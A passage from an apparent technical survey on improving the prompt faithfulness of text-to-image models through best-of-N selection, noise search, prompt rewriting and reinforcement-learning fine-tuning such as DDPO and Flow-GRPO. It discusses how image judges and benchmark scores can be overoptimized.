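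| Judge that selects | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SDXL, best of 3 | SDXL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random image) | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| CLIPScore | 4.05 | 4.01 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| PickScore | 4.09 | 4.09 | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| The human ratings themselves | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 |

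PickScore is a model trained on people's choices between images. Among the automatic scores, VQAScore produced the largest gains, 0.22 and 0.26 points with nine images. People evaluated the results, so these gains cannot come from VQAScore overrating the images it selected. They are about 40% of the gains from selecting by the human ratings. This comparison slightly understates VQAScore's relative performance, because the last row uses the same ratings to select and to evaluate, so its gains are partly due to raters who happened to be generous.

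When the number of candidates tripled, VQAScore's gain grew by a factor of 1.7 for DALL-E 3 and 2 for SDXL, close to the 1.75 that the normal formula predicts. On DALL-E 3, most of the gain came from the "advanced" prompts, which involve counting, comparison or logic. Choosing from nine images raised the rating from 3.77 to 4.05 on these prompts, but only from 4.51 to 4.62 on basic prompts, which had little room to improve.

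CLIPScore seemed to get worse at choosing DALL-E 3 images as the number of candidates grew. Its small gain with three images became a small loss with nine, and on advanced prompts the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.73. Chance might explain such small differences, and on SDXL CLIPScore kept improving. It is safer to conclude that CLIPScore was nearly useless for choosing among DALL-E 3's images than that it was harmful.

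### Selecting from 2,048 images

Xie and colleagues went much further with SANA-1.5, an open diffusion model with 4.8 billion parameters. They first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, but both rated the same image differently across runs and tended to pick the first image when choosing among several. So the researchers trained their own judge, VILA-Judge, from a vision-language model with two billion parameters.

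For training data, they wrote 15,654 prompts in GenEval's style, generated 160 images for each with another model, FLUX-schnell, and had GenEval's software label every image as right or wrong. VILA-Judge learned to predict those labels. To select images, it compares candidates in pairs. An image that gets a "yes" beats one that gets a "no", and if both get the same answer, the judge's confidence decides.

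| GenEval task | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With selection | SANA-1.5 | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Colors | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Position | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Attribute binding | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| All six tasks | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, ended up scoring higher than unassisted SANA-1.5. On position prompts, it had succeeded only 4% of the time. If every position prompt had the same 4% chance, 2,048 images would almost certainly include a correct one, so the remaining 25% failure rate must come from prompts that the model practically never gets right, from the judge's mistakes, or from both.

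The judge that selected the images was a different network from GenEval's detector, but it was trained on that detector's labels. Xie and colleagues kept GenEval's test prompts out of the training data, so the judge couldn't memorize them, though it could still learn the detector's tendencies, including its mistakes. If the detector tends to miss a cup in front of a busy background, for example, the judge will learn to give higher scores to images with plain backgrounds, and the GenEval score will rise without the images becoming more faithful to their prompts.

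Much of the gain is probably real, since a model that arranges two objects correctly in one image out of 25 produces some good images to choose from. But the researchers reported the benefit of selection only on GenEval, so we don't know how much of the 15-point gain would remain under human ratings or a held-out judge.

### Searching over noise

If a diffusion model adds no further noise after the start, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture, so choosing among images amounts to choosing among noises. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared three ways to search for a good one:

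- **Random search** draws independent noises and keeps the one whose picture scores highest, which is ordinary best-of-N.
- **Zero-order search** starts from one noise, tries several others at a fixed small distance, moves to the best and repeats. It needs no gradient from the judge.
- **Search over paths** stops partway through denoising, adds fresh noise to each half-finished picture in several ways, denoises the results a little further and continues with the highest-scoring ones.

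Ma and colleagues first tested random search on a model that generates images of a requested class of object, using a CLIP or DINO classifier to score them. DINO is another network trained to recognize the content of images. The Inception score rose, but the selected pictures became less varied, which worsened FID, the measure of distance from real photographs. They call this "verifier hacking", by analogy with reward hacking. The classifier scores each picture separately, so the search can keep selecting the same kind of picture. Zero-order search and search over paths lost less variety because they stay close to their starting points.

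For text prompts, they used FLUX.1-dev, an open model, and DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Random search chose from about 96 candidates per prompt. One judge, the aesthetic predictor, rates visual appeal from the image alone, while ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. A combined judge averaged the rankings from these two and CLIPScore. As a separate check, Gemini 1.5 Flash graded each selected image from 0 to 100.

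| Judge that selects | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting by a given judge raised that judge's own score most. Selecting by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score, and selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered CLIPScore, but only by 2 or 3% in each case. Gemini's grade, which was not used for selection, improved in every case. But it is weak evidence of faithfulness because it averages five qualities, including originality and emotional resonance, and only one of the five is accuracy to the prompt.

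A second test measured faithfulness more directly. The researchers selected from about 64 candidates for each prompt in T2I-CompBench, which scores colors with a VQA model and spatial relations with an object detector. Selecting by CLIPScore raised the color score from 0.77 to 0.80 and the spatial score from 0.24 to 0.30. Selecting by ImageReward raised them to 0.83 and 0.32, while selecting by the aesthetic predictor slightly lowered the color score. Because different models selected and scored the images, the gains are fair evidence that the selected images matched their prompts better, though no human raters confirmed it.

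With FLUX and the combined judge, the more cautious searches got lower grades from Gemini than random search did, 87.3 for zero-order search and 86.8 for search over paths. At around 100 candidates, overfitting to the judge seems to have done less harm than limiting the search, though more searching could change that. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that the images such methods find may work as adversarial examples against the judge, and suggests using them to train a more robust judge.

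### Repairing images instead of only choosing them

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a picture. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) uses a list of checks to decide what to do next. A language model first turns the prompt into a fixed list of objects, counts, attributes and relations. EPIC then generates an image from a reworded prompt and checks each item separately. A detector counts the objects, a CLIP-like model compares each object with its attributes, and a depth model helps decide what is behind what.

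If an image passes every check, EPIC stops. If a picture of "a brown dog left of two white cups" has three cups, an image editor can remove one. If the dog is on the wrong side, EPIC usually generates a new image, since moving an object often requires a new layout. It continues for up to 32 runs of the generator or editor and, if no image passes every check, returns the one that did best.

Mun and colleagues compared EPIC with best-of-32 selection on GenEval 2, using FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the generator and a model from the NVILA family as the judge for best-of-32. The main score is the geometric mean, across a prompt's atoms, of a VQA model's probability for the correct answer, so a single failed atom lowers it sharply. They also tested RAISE, the evolutionary search mentioned earlier, and a single image from the larger model FLUX.2-dev.

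| Method | GenEval 2 score | Runs of the generator or editor | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 34.2 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Best of 32 | 41.6 | 32 | 153 |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 19.8 | 718 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 | 176 |
| One image, FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | 1 | 66 |

Best-of-32 raised the score on prompts with three atoms from 63 to 76. On prompts with ten atoms it scored 16.5, slightly below the 17.2 for a single image, and with a smaller generator the score also fell, from 8.8 to 7.1. On the original GenEval, which has simpler prompts, best-of-32 raised the score from 85% to 96.4%, while EPIC reached only 90%. Selecting from 32 images works when they are likely to include a correct one and the judge can recognize it. At ten atoms, at least one of these conditions apparently fails.

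The judge seems to be a large part of the problem. When Mun and colleagues turned off editing, so that EPIC could only generate new images and check them, it used an average of 18.9 images and still scored 64.0, which is 22 points more than best-of-32. The reworded prompts also contributed, so the itemized checks don't account for the whole gain.

An audit by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found that when EPIC's checks passed an item, they were right 92% of the time, but they passed only 62% of the items that were satisfied. This strictness suits selection, because accepting a bad picture is worse than rejecting a good one and trying again. It is a problem for long prompts, though. If the errors were independent, a picture that satisfied all ten items in a prompt would pass every check less than 1% of the time, and EPIC would have to fall back on its best partial result.

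EPIC's selection and evaluation were not fully independent. Qwen3-VL-32B, which reads the prompts and makes some of EPIC's checks, also computed the GenEval 2 scores when the experiment was repeated with five random seeds. Most of EPIC's checks use other models, so this overlap probably doesn't explain its 30-point lead over best-of-32, but it may have inflated that lead.

The human results are much less impressive. In a blinded study, 25 volunteers compared EPIC's images for the DrawBench prompts with those of the other methods. Counting ties as half, they preferred EPIC on prompt match in 54% of comparisons with single images and 49% of those with best-of-32. Neither result was statistically significant. The study doesn't refute EPIC's gains on GenEval 2, which has more prompts with many exact requirements, but it suggests that users with ordinary prompts might not notice an improvement.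 No human raters compared best-of-32 with single images. Best-of-32 scored slightly higher on an automatic quality measure that ignores the prompt, 4.86 out of 5 versus 4.83, so selection didn't make the pictures worse by that measure.

### What the extra images cost

For SANA-1.5, generating an image takes about 49 trillion operations and judging it takes another 9 trillion, so selecting from 2,048 images takes about 2,400 times as much computation as making one. At the speed Xie and colleagues report for a single A100 graphics processor, generation alone would take more than two hours per prompt, for a gain of 15 points on GenEval. Selecting from nine images with VQAScore takes far less computation, but going from three DALL-E 3 images to nine still triples the computation for generation and adds 0.09 points to the human rating.

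Using a larger generator can work better than choosing the best of many images from a smaller one. FLUX.2-dev scored slightly higher on GenEval 2 with one image than the smaller FLUX.2 model did with best-of-32, and took less than half the time. Ma and colleagues found the opposite with older models. With search, PixArt-Σ, a small generator, received a grade of 85.6 from Gemini, compared with 84.3 for FLUX.1-dev with one image. The search used less than a tenth of the computation FLUX.1-dev needs for one image. They also found that search helps little when the small model is much weaker than the large one to begin with.

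EPIC generates fewer images than best-of-32 but takes slightly longer, because it spends more time on checking. Judging can also take up most of the time when the generator is very fast. A vision-language judge normally needs the finished picture, which the program must decode from the generator's compressed representation and then encode again for the judge. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, trained a judge that reads the internal state of a one-step generator directly. With a few candidates per prompt, this cut the total time for generating and judging by 63%, and it improved the GenEval result by 2.7% when given the same amount of time.

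## What does rewriting prompts to raise a score achieve?

Best-of-N selection keeps the user's prompt and changes only the noise. But a generator that ignores part of a request may follow that part when the request is reworded, so a program can also search over prompts. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a search, called OPT2I.

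### The OPT2I loop

OPT2I combines an image generator, a language model and a judge, and retrains none of them.

1. The generator makes four images from the user's prompt, and the judge scores each one. Their average is the prompt's score.
2. The language model receives the user's prompt and up to five of the best prompts so far, with their scores and the judge's results for each part of the request.
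3. It proposes five new wordings that should keep the meaning and score higher.
4. The generator makes four images from each new wording, and the judge scores them against the user's original prompt.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 30 times, or until a prompt reaches the target score, and returns the best prompt it has found.

If p₀ is the user's prompt and S is the score, the search looks for

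max over p of the average of S(p₀, I) for images I made from p.

In this formula, the judge scores images against the original prompt, p₀. If it scored them against the revised prompt, the language model could raise the score by describing something easier to draw.

One of the two scores Mañas and colleagues used was DSG. For the prompt "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow", DSG checks whether there is a bike, whether it is lying on the ground and whether it is covered in snow. If four images all show a bike, but it is lying down in only two and has snow on it in three, the score is (4 + 2 + 3)/12, or 75%. The language model receives the result of each check, so it might respond to the low result for the bike's position by proposing "a snow-covered bike lying flat on its side on the ground". If the bike lies down in all four new images and the snow results stay the same, the score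 rises to 11/12, or 92%.

The other score, decomposed CLIPScore, compares the image separately with each noun phrase, here "a bike", "the ground" and "snow", and averages the results, so an image of a bike standing upright beside a snowdrift could score just as well.

### Gains over random paraphrasing

The researchers tested OPT2I on 2,000 COCO captions and on 185 prompts from the hardest categories of PartiPrompts, a collection of often unrealistic test prompts. For comparison, the same language models wrote 150 paraphrases of each prompt without seeing any scores, and the program kept the best one. This table shows the gains in DSG score over the original prompts, in percentage points.

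| Generator and language model | COCO, paraphrases | COCO, OPT2I | PartiPrompts, paraphrases | PartiPrompts, OPT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM-2.1, Llama-2 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 22.2 |
| LDM-2.1, GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| CDM-M, Llama-2 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 24.9 |

Most of the gain comes from trying many wordings and keeping the best. Feedback from the judge added three points at most. COCO left little room for improvement, because the original captions already scored 86.5% on average.

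Image quality held up fairly well after rewording. With LDM-2.1, Llama-2 and DSG, FID improved slightly, from 34.6 to 33.3. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover, rose from 47% to 54%, while precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 82% to 79%. Precision fell further, to 71%, when the search used decomposed CLIPScore instead of DSG.

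Mañas and colleagues also compared OPT2I with selection alone, generating 600 images from each original PartiPrompts prompt and picking the best by DSG. OPT2I's best images scored higher than these, and the best images from random paraphrases scored lower, perhaps because some paraphrases strayed from the request. But the researchers used DSG both to select and to grade the images, so the comparison doesn't show that people would see the same difference.

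### Why the best score overstates the gain

A prompt's score is an average over only four images, so keeping the highest of 150 such averages favors lucky prompts, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law again. Let τ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true average scores, σ the standard deviation among images from one prompt, and M the number of images per prompt. If the scores are normally distributed and the average revision is as good as the original, then

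apparent gain = m_N × √(τ² + σ²/M)

real gain = m_N × τ² / √(τ² + σ²/M)

As before, m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 2.65 for 150 prompts. Suppose τ is 5 points and σ is 10, values invented for illustration. With four images per prompt, the highest-scoring prompt appears to gain 19 points, but new images from it would gain only 9 on average. With 16 images per prompt, the apparent gain is 15 points and the real gain 12. The formula is only a rough guide to OPT2I's results, because OPT2I's revisions build on each other.

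Where possible, Mañas and colleagues used the same four starting noises for every prompt. This removes luck that affects all wordings equally, but a wording can still happen to work well with those four noises. When they used one image per prompt, the best scores rose more than with four or ten images, while the average scores hardly differed. They attribute this to single-image scores varying more, which fits the formula.

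The reported gains appear to have been measured on the same images that the search used to choose the prompts. That is fine for a user who keeps those images, apart from any errors by the judge. It is a problem for any claim that the new prompt works better in general, which was the researchers' aim.

The average score of all five prompts proposed in a round is less affected, because the program has not yet picked among them. With DSG on PartiPrompts, this average rose by less than 5%. The prompt that OPT2I returns is probably better than the average proposal, so its real gain may lie between that small rise and the 20 to 25 points in the table.

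### What a search over wording can exploit

Rewriting prompts leaves the generator's weights fixed, so each picture is one that the original model makes from some ordinary sentence. A language model cannot control thousands of individual pixels through wording, whereas the gradient attacks on CLIP set them directly. But rewording is less constrained than best-of-N selection, because a new prompt can produce pictures that the user's own wording almost never would.

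The search can still select prompts whose images the judge wrongly scores highly. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", all the optimized prompts reached a DSG score of 100%, but the images still had the wrong number of teacups. Further search cannot raise a perfect score. Optimizing for decomposed CLIPScore produced a small-scale version of the overoptimization curve. The images for a prompt about a toilet improved at first, then got worse as the revisions overemphasized some elements, while the score kept rising.

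Revisions can also make an item easier to recognize by changing it. In one case the language model replaced "a flower" with "a vibrant flower arrangement". This makes a "yes" to "Is there a flower?" more likely, but it isn't quite what the user asked for.

The scoring may omit other parts of the request. Decomposed CLIPScore keeps only the wires, the road and the cars from "Many electronic wires pass over the road with few cars on it", so a revision that fills the road with traffic doesn't lower the score. DSG includes a question about whether there are few cars, but its questions can be wrong too. It turned "A horse and several cows feed on hay" into "Is the horse on the hay?", which rewards an image of a horse standing on the hay.

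### Rewriters trained by reinforcement learning

OPT2I took about 10 minutes per COCO caption and 28 per PartiPrompts prompt on a V100 graphics processor. Later systems avoid most of this cost by training a language model to rewrite any prompt in one pass. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The rewriter produces several versions of a prompt, the generator makes an image from each, and a judge assigns each image a reward r_i. The training signal for version i is its advantage:

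A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes versions of the prompt with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, usually with a KL penalty. The generator doesn't change, as in OPT2I.

In *RePrompt*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to reason about the scene before writing a new prompt. The reward combined a score from the preference model ImageReward, a grade from GPT-4V, and checks on the output's format and length. FLUX.1-dev generated the images. They tested the rewriter on GenEval, whose detector was not used in the reward.

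| Prompts for FLUX.1-dev | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval's own | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Rewritten by untuned Qwen2.5-3B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten by RePrompt | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The rewriter also raised GenEval scores for two generators it had not trained with, by six points for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and eight for PixArt-Σ. These gains can't come from training against GenEval's detector. But Wu and colleagues built their training prompts from GenEval's six templates, using other objects, so the rewriter had already been trained on this kind of prompt. On T2I-CompBench, which has more varied prompts, FLUX.1-dev's spatial score rose from 0.25 to 0.33, but its texture score didn't improve.

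Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed judge, AlignEvaluator, trained on images annotated on 24 points, including counting, negation and the placement of text. With the trained rewriter, the accuracy of the generator HunyuanImage 2.1 rose by an average of 5.1% across the same 24 categories. Accuracy rose by 15% on counting and fell by less than 1% in two categories. The paper doesn't identify who or what judged this accuracy, and it compares only images made with and without the rewriter. Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter had already been trained on more than 485,000 examples written by a larger model and selected with human help, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to reinforcement learning.

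*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from independent judges. It introduces StruPO, a rewriter trained to delete, reorder and insert words in prompts. Training averages the reward over three images for each edit to reduce the effect of lucky images. Part of the reward comes from models that check objects and relations. The same models compute relation recall, the share of requested relations they find, so the researchers also had Gemini answer questions about the images as an independent check. These are the results for 2,000 prompts from Lexica, a website of image prompts.

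| Prompt | Relation recall | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original with a style suffix | 59.6 | 77.6 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Rewritten by Promptist | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Rewritten by StruPO | 69.6 | 82.4 |

Promptist is an older rewriter trained mainly to make images more attractive. StruPO led it by eight points on relation recall but only three on Gemini's score. The smaller lead with an outside judge is consistent with part of the gain being specific to the training judge, though the two scales differ.

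People also preferred StruPO's images. In blind comparisons, 15 annotators who saw the original prompt judged that StruPO's images matched it better than Promptist's 36% of the time and worse 27% of the time; the rest were ties. StruPO's lead grew from 9 to 16 points on prompts with at least three relations. The five comparisons show that StruPO is better than other rewriters, but none included images from the user's unedited prompt, so we can't tell how much it improves on leaving the prompt alone.

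*SCOPE* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and used the GenEval and T2I-CompBench evaluators as the reward. It adjusts GRPO so that all words in a phrase such as "four handbags" get the same weight in an update. GenEval scores rose from 0.65 to 0.84 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.87 to 0.95 for the stronger Qwen-Image. The test used new prompts and fresh seeds, which rules out memorized prompts and lucky noise, but the rewriter may have learned to exploit the evaluators' errors.

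One of SCOPE's rewrites asks for "four handbags in a neat row", each on a white pedestal that the user didn't request. This layout probably helps the generator draw the right number, and it also makes the handbags easier for GenEval's detector to count, because the detector tends to merge overlapping objects.

A rewriter's benefit may also depend on the generator it was trained with. *PromptRL* (2026) trains the two together and acknowledges that they partly adapt to each other. Its rewriter still improved GenEval results for other generators, though less than rewriters trained for each of those generators did.

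### Rewriting without a score

A language model can expand a prompt without any feedback from a judge. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4, which had no training on image scores, achieved six of the ten points that RePrompt gained with FLUX.1-dev. Nearly all the improvement was in position and attribute binding, while counting got worse. Spelling out a layout can help a generator with requests it rarely gets, such as "a couch below a vase". Human raters have also found images from rewritten GenEval prompts more accurate.

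Expanding prompts can also lower scores. Jiao and colleagues tried the prompt rewriter from another image model, Z-Image, without further training. It lowered Qwen-Image's GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.76 and SD3's from 0.63 to 0.42, but raised SD3's average on T2I-CompBench from 0.54 to 0.57. Their reproduction of RePrompt also lowered Qwen-Image's GenEval score, to 0.83. A strong generator may already follow short prompts well, in which case a longer version mainly adds opportunities for error.

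### A fair test

A test of rewriting should generate images from both the original prompt and the chosen rewrite, using the same number of fresh seeds for each, and have a held-out judge or human raters compare them. To measure what tuning to a score adds, researchers also need to test an ordinary language model's rewrite and, for a search like OPT2I, random paraphrases with the same image budget.

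As in OPT2I, whoever judges the images must work from the user's original prompt. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) adds a check in which a language model assesses whether the optimized prompt means the same as the original. This can catch a dropped requirement even if the image evaluation doesn't test for it, but it can't show whether the generator followed the new prompt.

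## How is an image generator trained on a faithfulness score?

Rewriting prompts and choosing among finished images leave the generator unchanged, so most of these methods need extra computation for every request. Training on a score changes the generator's weights. This takes a lot of computation at the start, but afterwards a single image made from the user's own prompt is more likely to score well.

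In ordinary training, a diffusion model predicts noise that the training program added, so the right answer is known at every step. A faithfulness score is computed only on the finished picture, and it doesn't come with a corrected picture to copy. The training method must therefore use the score to determine how each denoising step should change.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated denoising like a game in which the player makes many moves and learns the result at the end. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), translates the process into the terms of reinforcement learning:

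- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image x_t.
- The action is the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}.
- The policy, which chooses the actions, is the generator.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when it is the judge's score r(x_0, c) for the finished image x_0.

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of what the model did, so it needs a way to calculate that probability. For a whole picture this is impractical, because countless sequences of noisy images could lead to it. A single step is much simpler. The model predicts an average, and the sampler adds normally distributed noise of known variance, so a textbook formula gives the probability of x_{t−1}. The direction in which to change the weights is then

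∇J = average of r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where J is the expected reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. Suppose the noise in one step happened to push a half-finished picture toward a second cup, and the finished picture scored well. The update moves the model's prediction for that step toward where the noise pushed it. Every step of the picture gets the same credit, including steps that made no difference, and only averaging over many pictures separates the useful ones from the rest.

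Black and colleagues collected 256 images per round, each generated in 50 steps. They normalized the rewards separately for each prompt, so an image counted as good if it scored above average for its prompt. Otherwise, training would mostly reward images for coming from easy prompts.

The faithfulness reward was the similarity between the prompt and a description of the image written by LLaVA, a vision-language model. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Before training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 never drew that example correctly, so training on it alone would probably have failed because there was no success to reinforce. The model learned to draw it better by training on other prompts, and it also improved on new animals and activities. The evidence for better faithfulness was sample pictures and the rising reward, without human ratings. The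 pictures also became more cartoon-like, perhaps because LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily or because animals on bicycles appear mostly in cartoons.

A simpler approach is to fine-tune the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those that score high. Black and colleagues compared this with DDPO on three other rewards, two based on file size and one on attractiveness, and DDPO scored higher on all three.

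### Following the judge's gradient

DDPO treats the judge as a black box, so it can use a detector's count or even a person's verdict. If the judge is a neural network, training can also use its gradient:

∇J = average of (∂r/∂x_0) × (∂x_0/∂θ)

Here θ stands for the generator's weights. The first factor describes how the score changes with each color value in the image, and the second describes how each color value changes with the weights. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the first factor contains 786,432 numbers, while DDPO gets one number per image.

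Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) in *ImageReward*. The generator removes noise up to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, and sends the judge's gradient back through that prediction. The researchers chose the range of steps by scoring such predictions throughout a 40-step process. The scores were all low up to step 15, and they clearly separated good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30. The training also includes the ordinary denoising loss on captioned pictures, which keeps the model from overfitting to the judge too quickly.

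*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that carries the gradient through the entire denoising process. To save memory, it trains a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. But the gradients grew uncontrollably as they passed back through many steps. Passing the gradient through only the last step gave the best result for the computation used, and it still changed the model's behavior at earlier steps because all steps share the same weights. Xu and colleagues had found last-step training very unstable, so its success probably depends on other details of the setup.

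The additional information makes training much faster. When trained on an attractiveness score, DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. In a larger run, Clark and colleagues combined that score with two preference models, whose scores also depend on the prompt. After this training, the generator drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, up from less than half the time.

An object detector can also provide a gradient if the reward uses its confidence instead of a pass-or-fail result. In one experiment, the reward was the total confidence and box area for "strawberry" in pictures of "a bowl of fruit", and training added strawberries to the bowl. Larger boxes also raised the reward, so it didn't measure only whether strawberries were present. Another experiment deliberately trained the generator to make a classifier label the image as a cat when the prompt asked for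 a mouse. The resulting animals kept their mouse shape but had catlike textures. Training with the gradient favors whatever raises the score, even if a person would disagree with the score.

### Why a flow model needs added noise

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching. Training mixes a real picture x_0 with pure noise x_1,

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

and teaches the network to predict the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, the direction from picture to noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and takes steps of size h in the opposite direction:

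x_{t−h} = x_t − h v

In a deterministic flow model, the starting noise determines everything that follows, which causes two problems for reinforcement learning, according to *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The probability that DDPO needs for each step takes a lot of computation, and the model has too little opportunity to try alternatives because only the starting noise varies. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on training flow models with reinforcement learning as a search for updates that avoid the heavy computation.

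Flow-GRPO replaces the deterministic sampler during training with a random one:

x_{t−h} = x_t − h v − h (σ_t² / 2t) n + σ_t √h ε

The last term adds fresh noise ε in an amount set by σ_t. In the term before it, n = x_t + (1 − t) v is the model's estimate of the noise x_1 already in the picture, which follows from the definitions of x_t and v. The sampler removes extra old noise to make up for the new noise it adds. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that, for very small steps, the images at each t have the same distribution as under the original sampler. With 40 steps, pictures from the two samplers looked equally good.

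The amount of noise is σ_t = a √(t/(1 − t)), which is large early on, when the layout is not yet settled, and shrinks as the picture takes shape. With a = 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but much higher values ruined the images and left no reward to learn from.

Generating images takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues use only 10 steps for each training image. These images are blurry and have odd colors, but they are good enough to compare. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. For testing, the model uses 40 steps.

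### One update, step by step

Flow-GRPO learns with GRPO, the method that many prompt rewriters use. The older proximal policy optimization usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares each result with the average of its group. In Flow-GRPO, the group is 24 images that the current generator makes for one prompt with the random sampler. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then raises or lowers the probability of the denoising steps that produced each image, depending on its advantage.

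For a counting prompt, the reward is

r = 1 − |detected number − requested number| / requested number

For "a photo of three cats", a group of only four images might look like this:

| Image | Cats detected | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.5 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The picture with two cats counts as slightly worse than average, and the picture with one cat counts as much worse. A pass-or-fail score would have given both pictures an advantage of −1, so the model wouldn't have learned that two cats is closer to three than one is.

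Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences. If a VQA model gave four images scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.801 and 0.799, the advantages would be the same as in the table, even though the differences might come entirely from the model's errors.

The model learns nothing from a group of images that all earn the same reward. When each image has a 2% chance of earning any reward, all 24 images in a group earn nothing 62% of the time. In *OP-GRPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify this as one of two reasons why such training often takes thousands of hours of processor time. The other is that Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round. Their variant stores high-scoring images and puts one of them into some later groups, correcting for the fact that an older version of the model produced it. On average, it needed about a third as many training steps to match Flow-GRPO's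 final results.

The update itself compares two versions of the generator. Let q be the probability of a step under the weights being trained, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the images. With A for the advantage, training maximizes the average over all steps and images of

min(q A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β KL

Here ε is a small constant, and the clip function replaces any q outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. For the first picture of three cats, A is 0.9, so making the step more probable raises this part of the objective only until q reaches 1 + ε. For the picture with one cat, lowering q helps only until it reaches 1 − ε. If an update has moved q in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves the incentive to move it back, even from outside the range. DDPO clips in the same way, and Black and colleagues needed an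 unusually small ε of 0.0001.

Clipping limits the change within a round, but over hundreds of rounds the generator could still move a long way. The second part of the formula, the KL penalty, limits the distance from the original generator. Because the steps are normally distributed, it has a simple form:

KL = (h/2) × (σ_t (1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)² × |v_new − v_original|²

The penalty therefore grows with the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original networks predict. For GenEval, β is 0.04. Without the penalty, the score rose just as high, but the pictures got visibly worse.

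### Training on GenEval

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) with rewards computed by GenEval's evaluation software. They used the formula above for counting prompts. For color and position prompts, an image earned part of the reward if it had the right number of objects, and the rest if the color or position was also right. This partial credit lets the model learn before it can satisfy the whole prompt.

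They also used GenEval's scripts to write the training prompts, filling its templates with random combinations of objects, numbers, colors and positions. They removed every test prompt, including versions that differed only in the order of the objects. They included more prompts for tasks the original model did badly on.

| GenEval task | Share of training prompts | SD3.5-M | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
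| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colors | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
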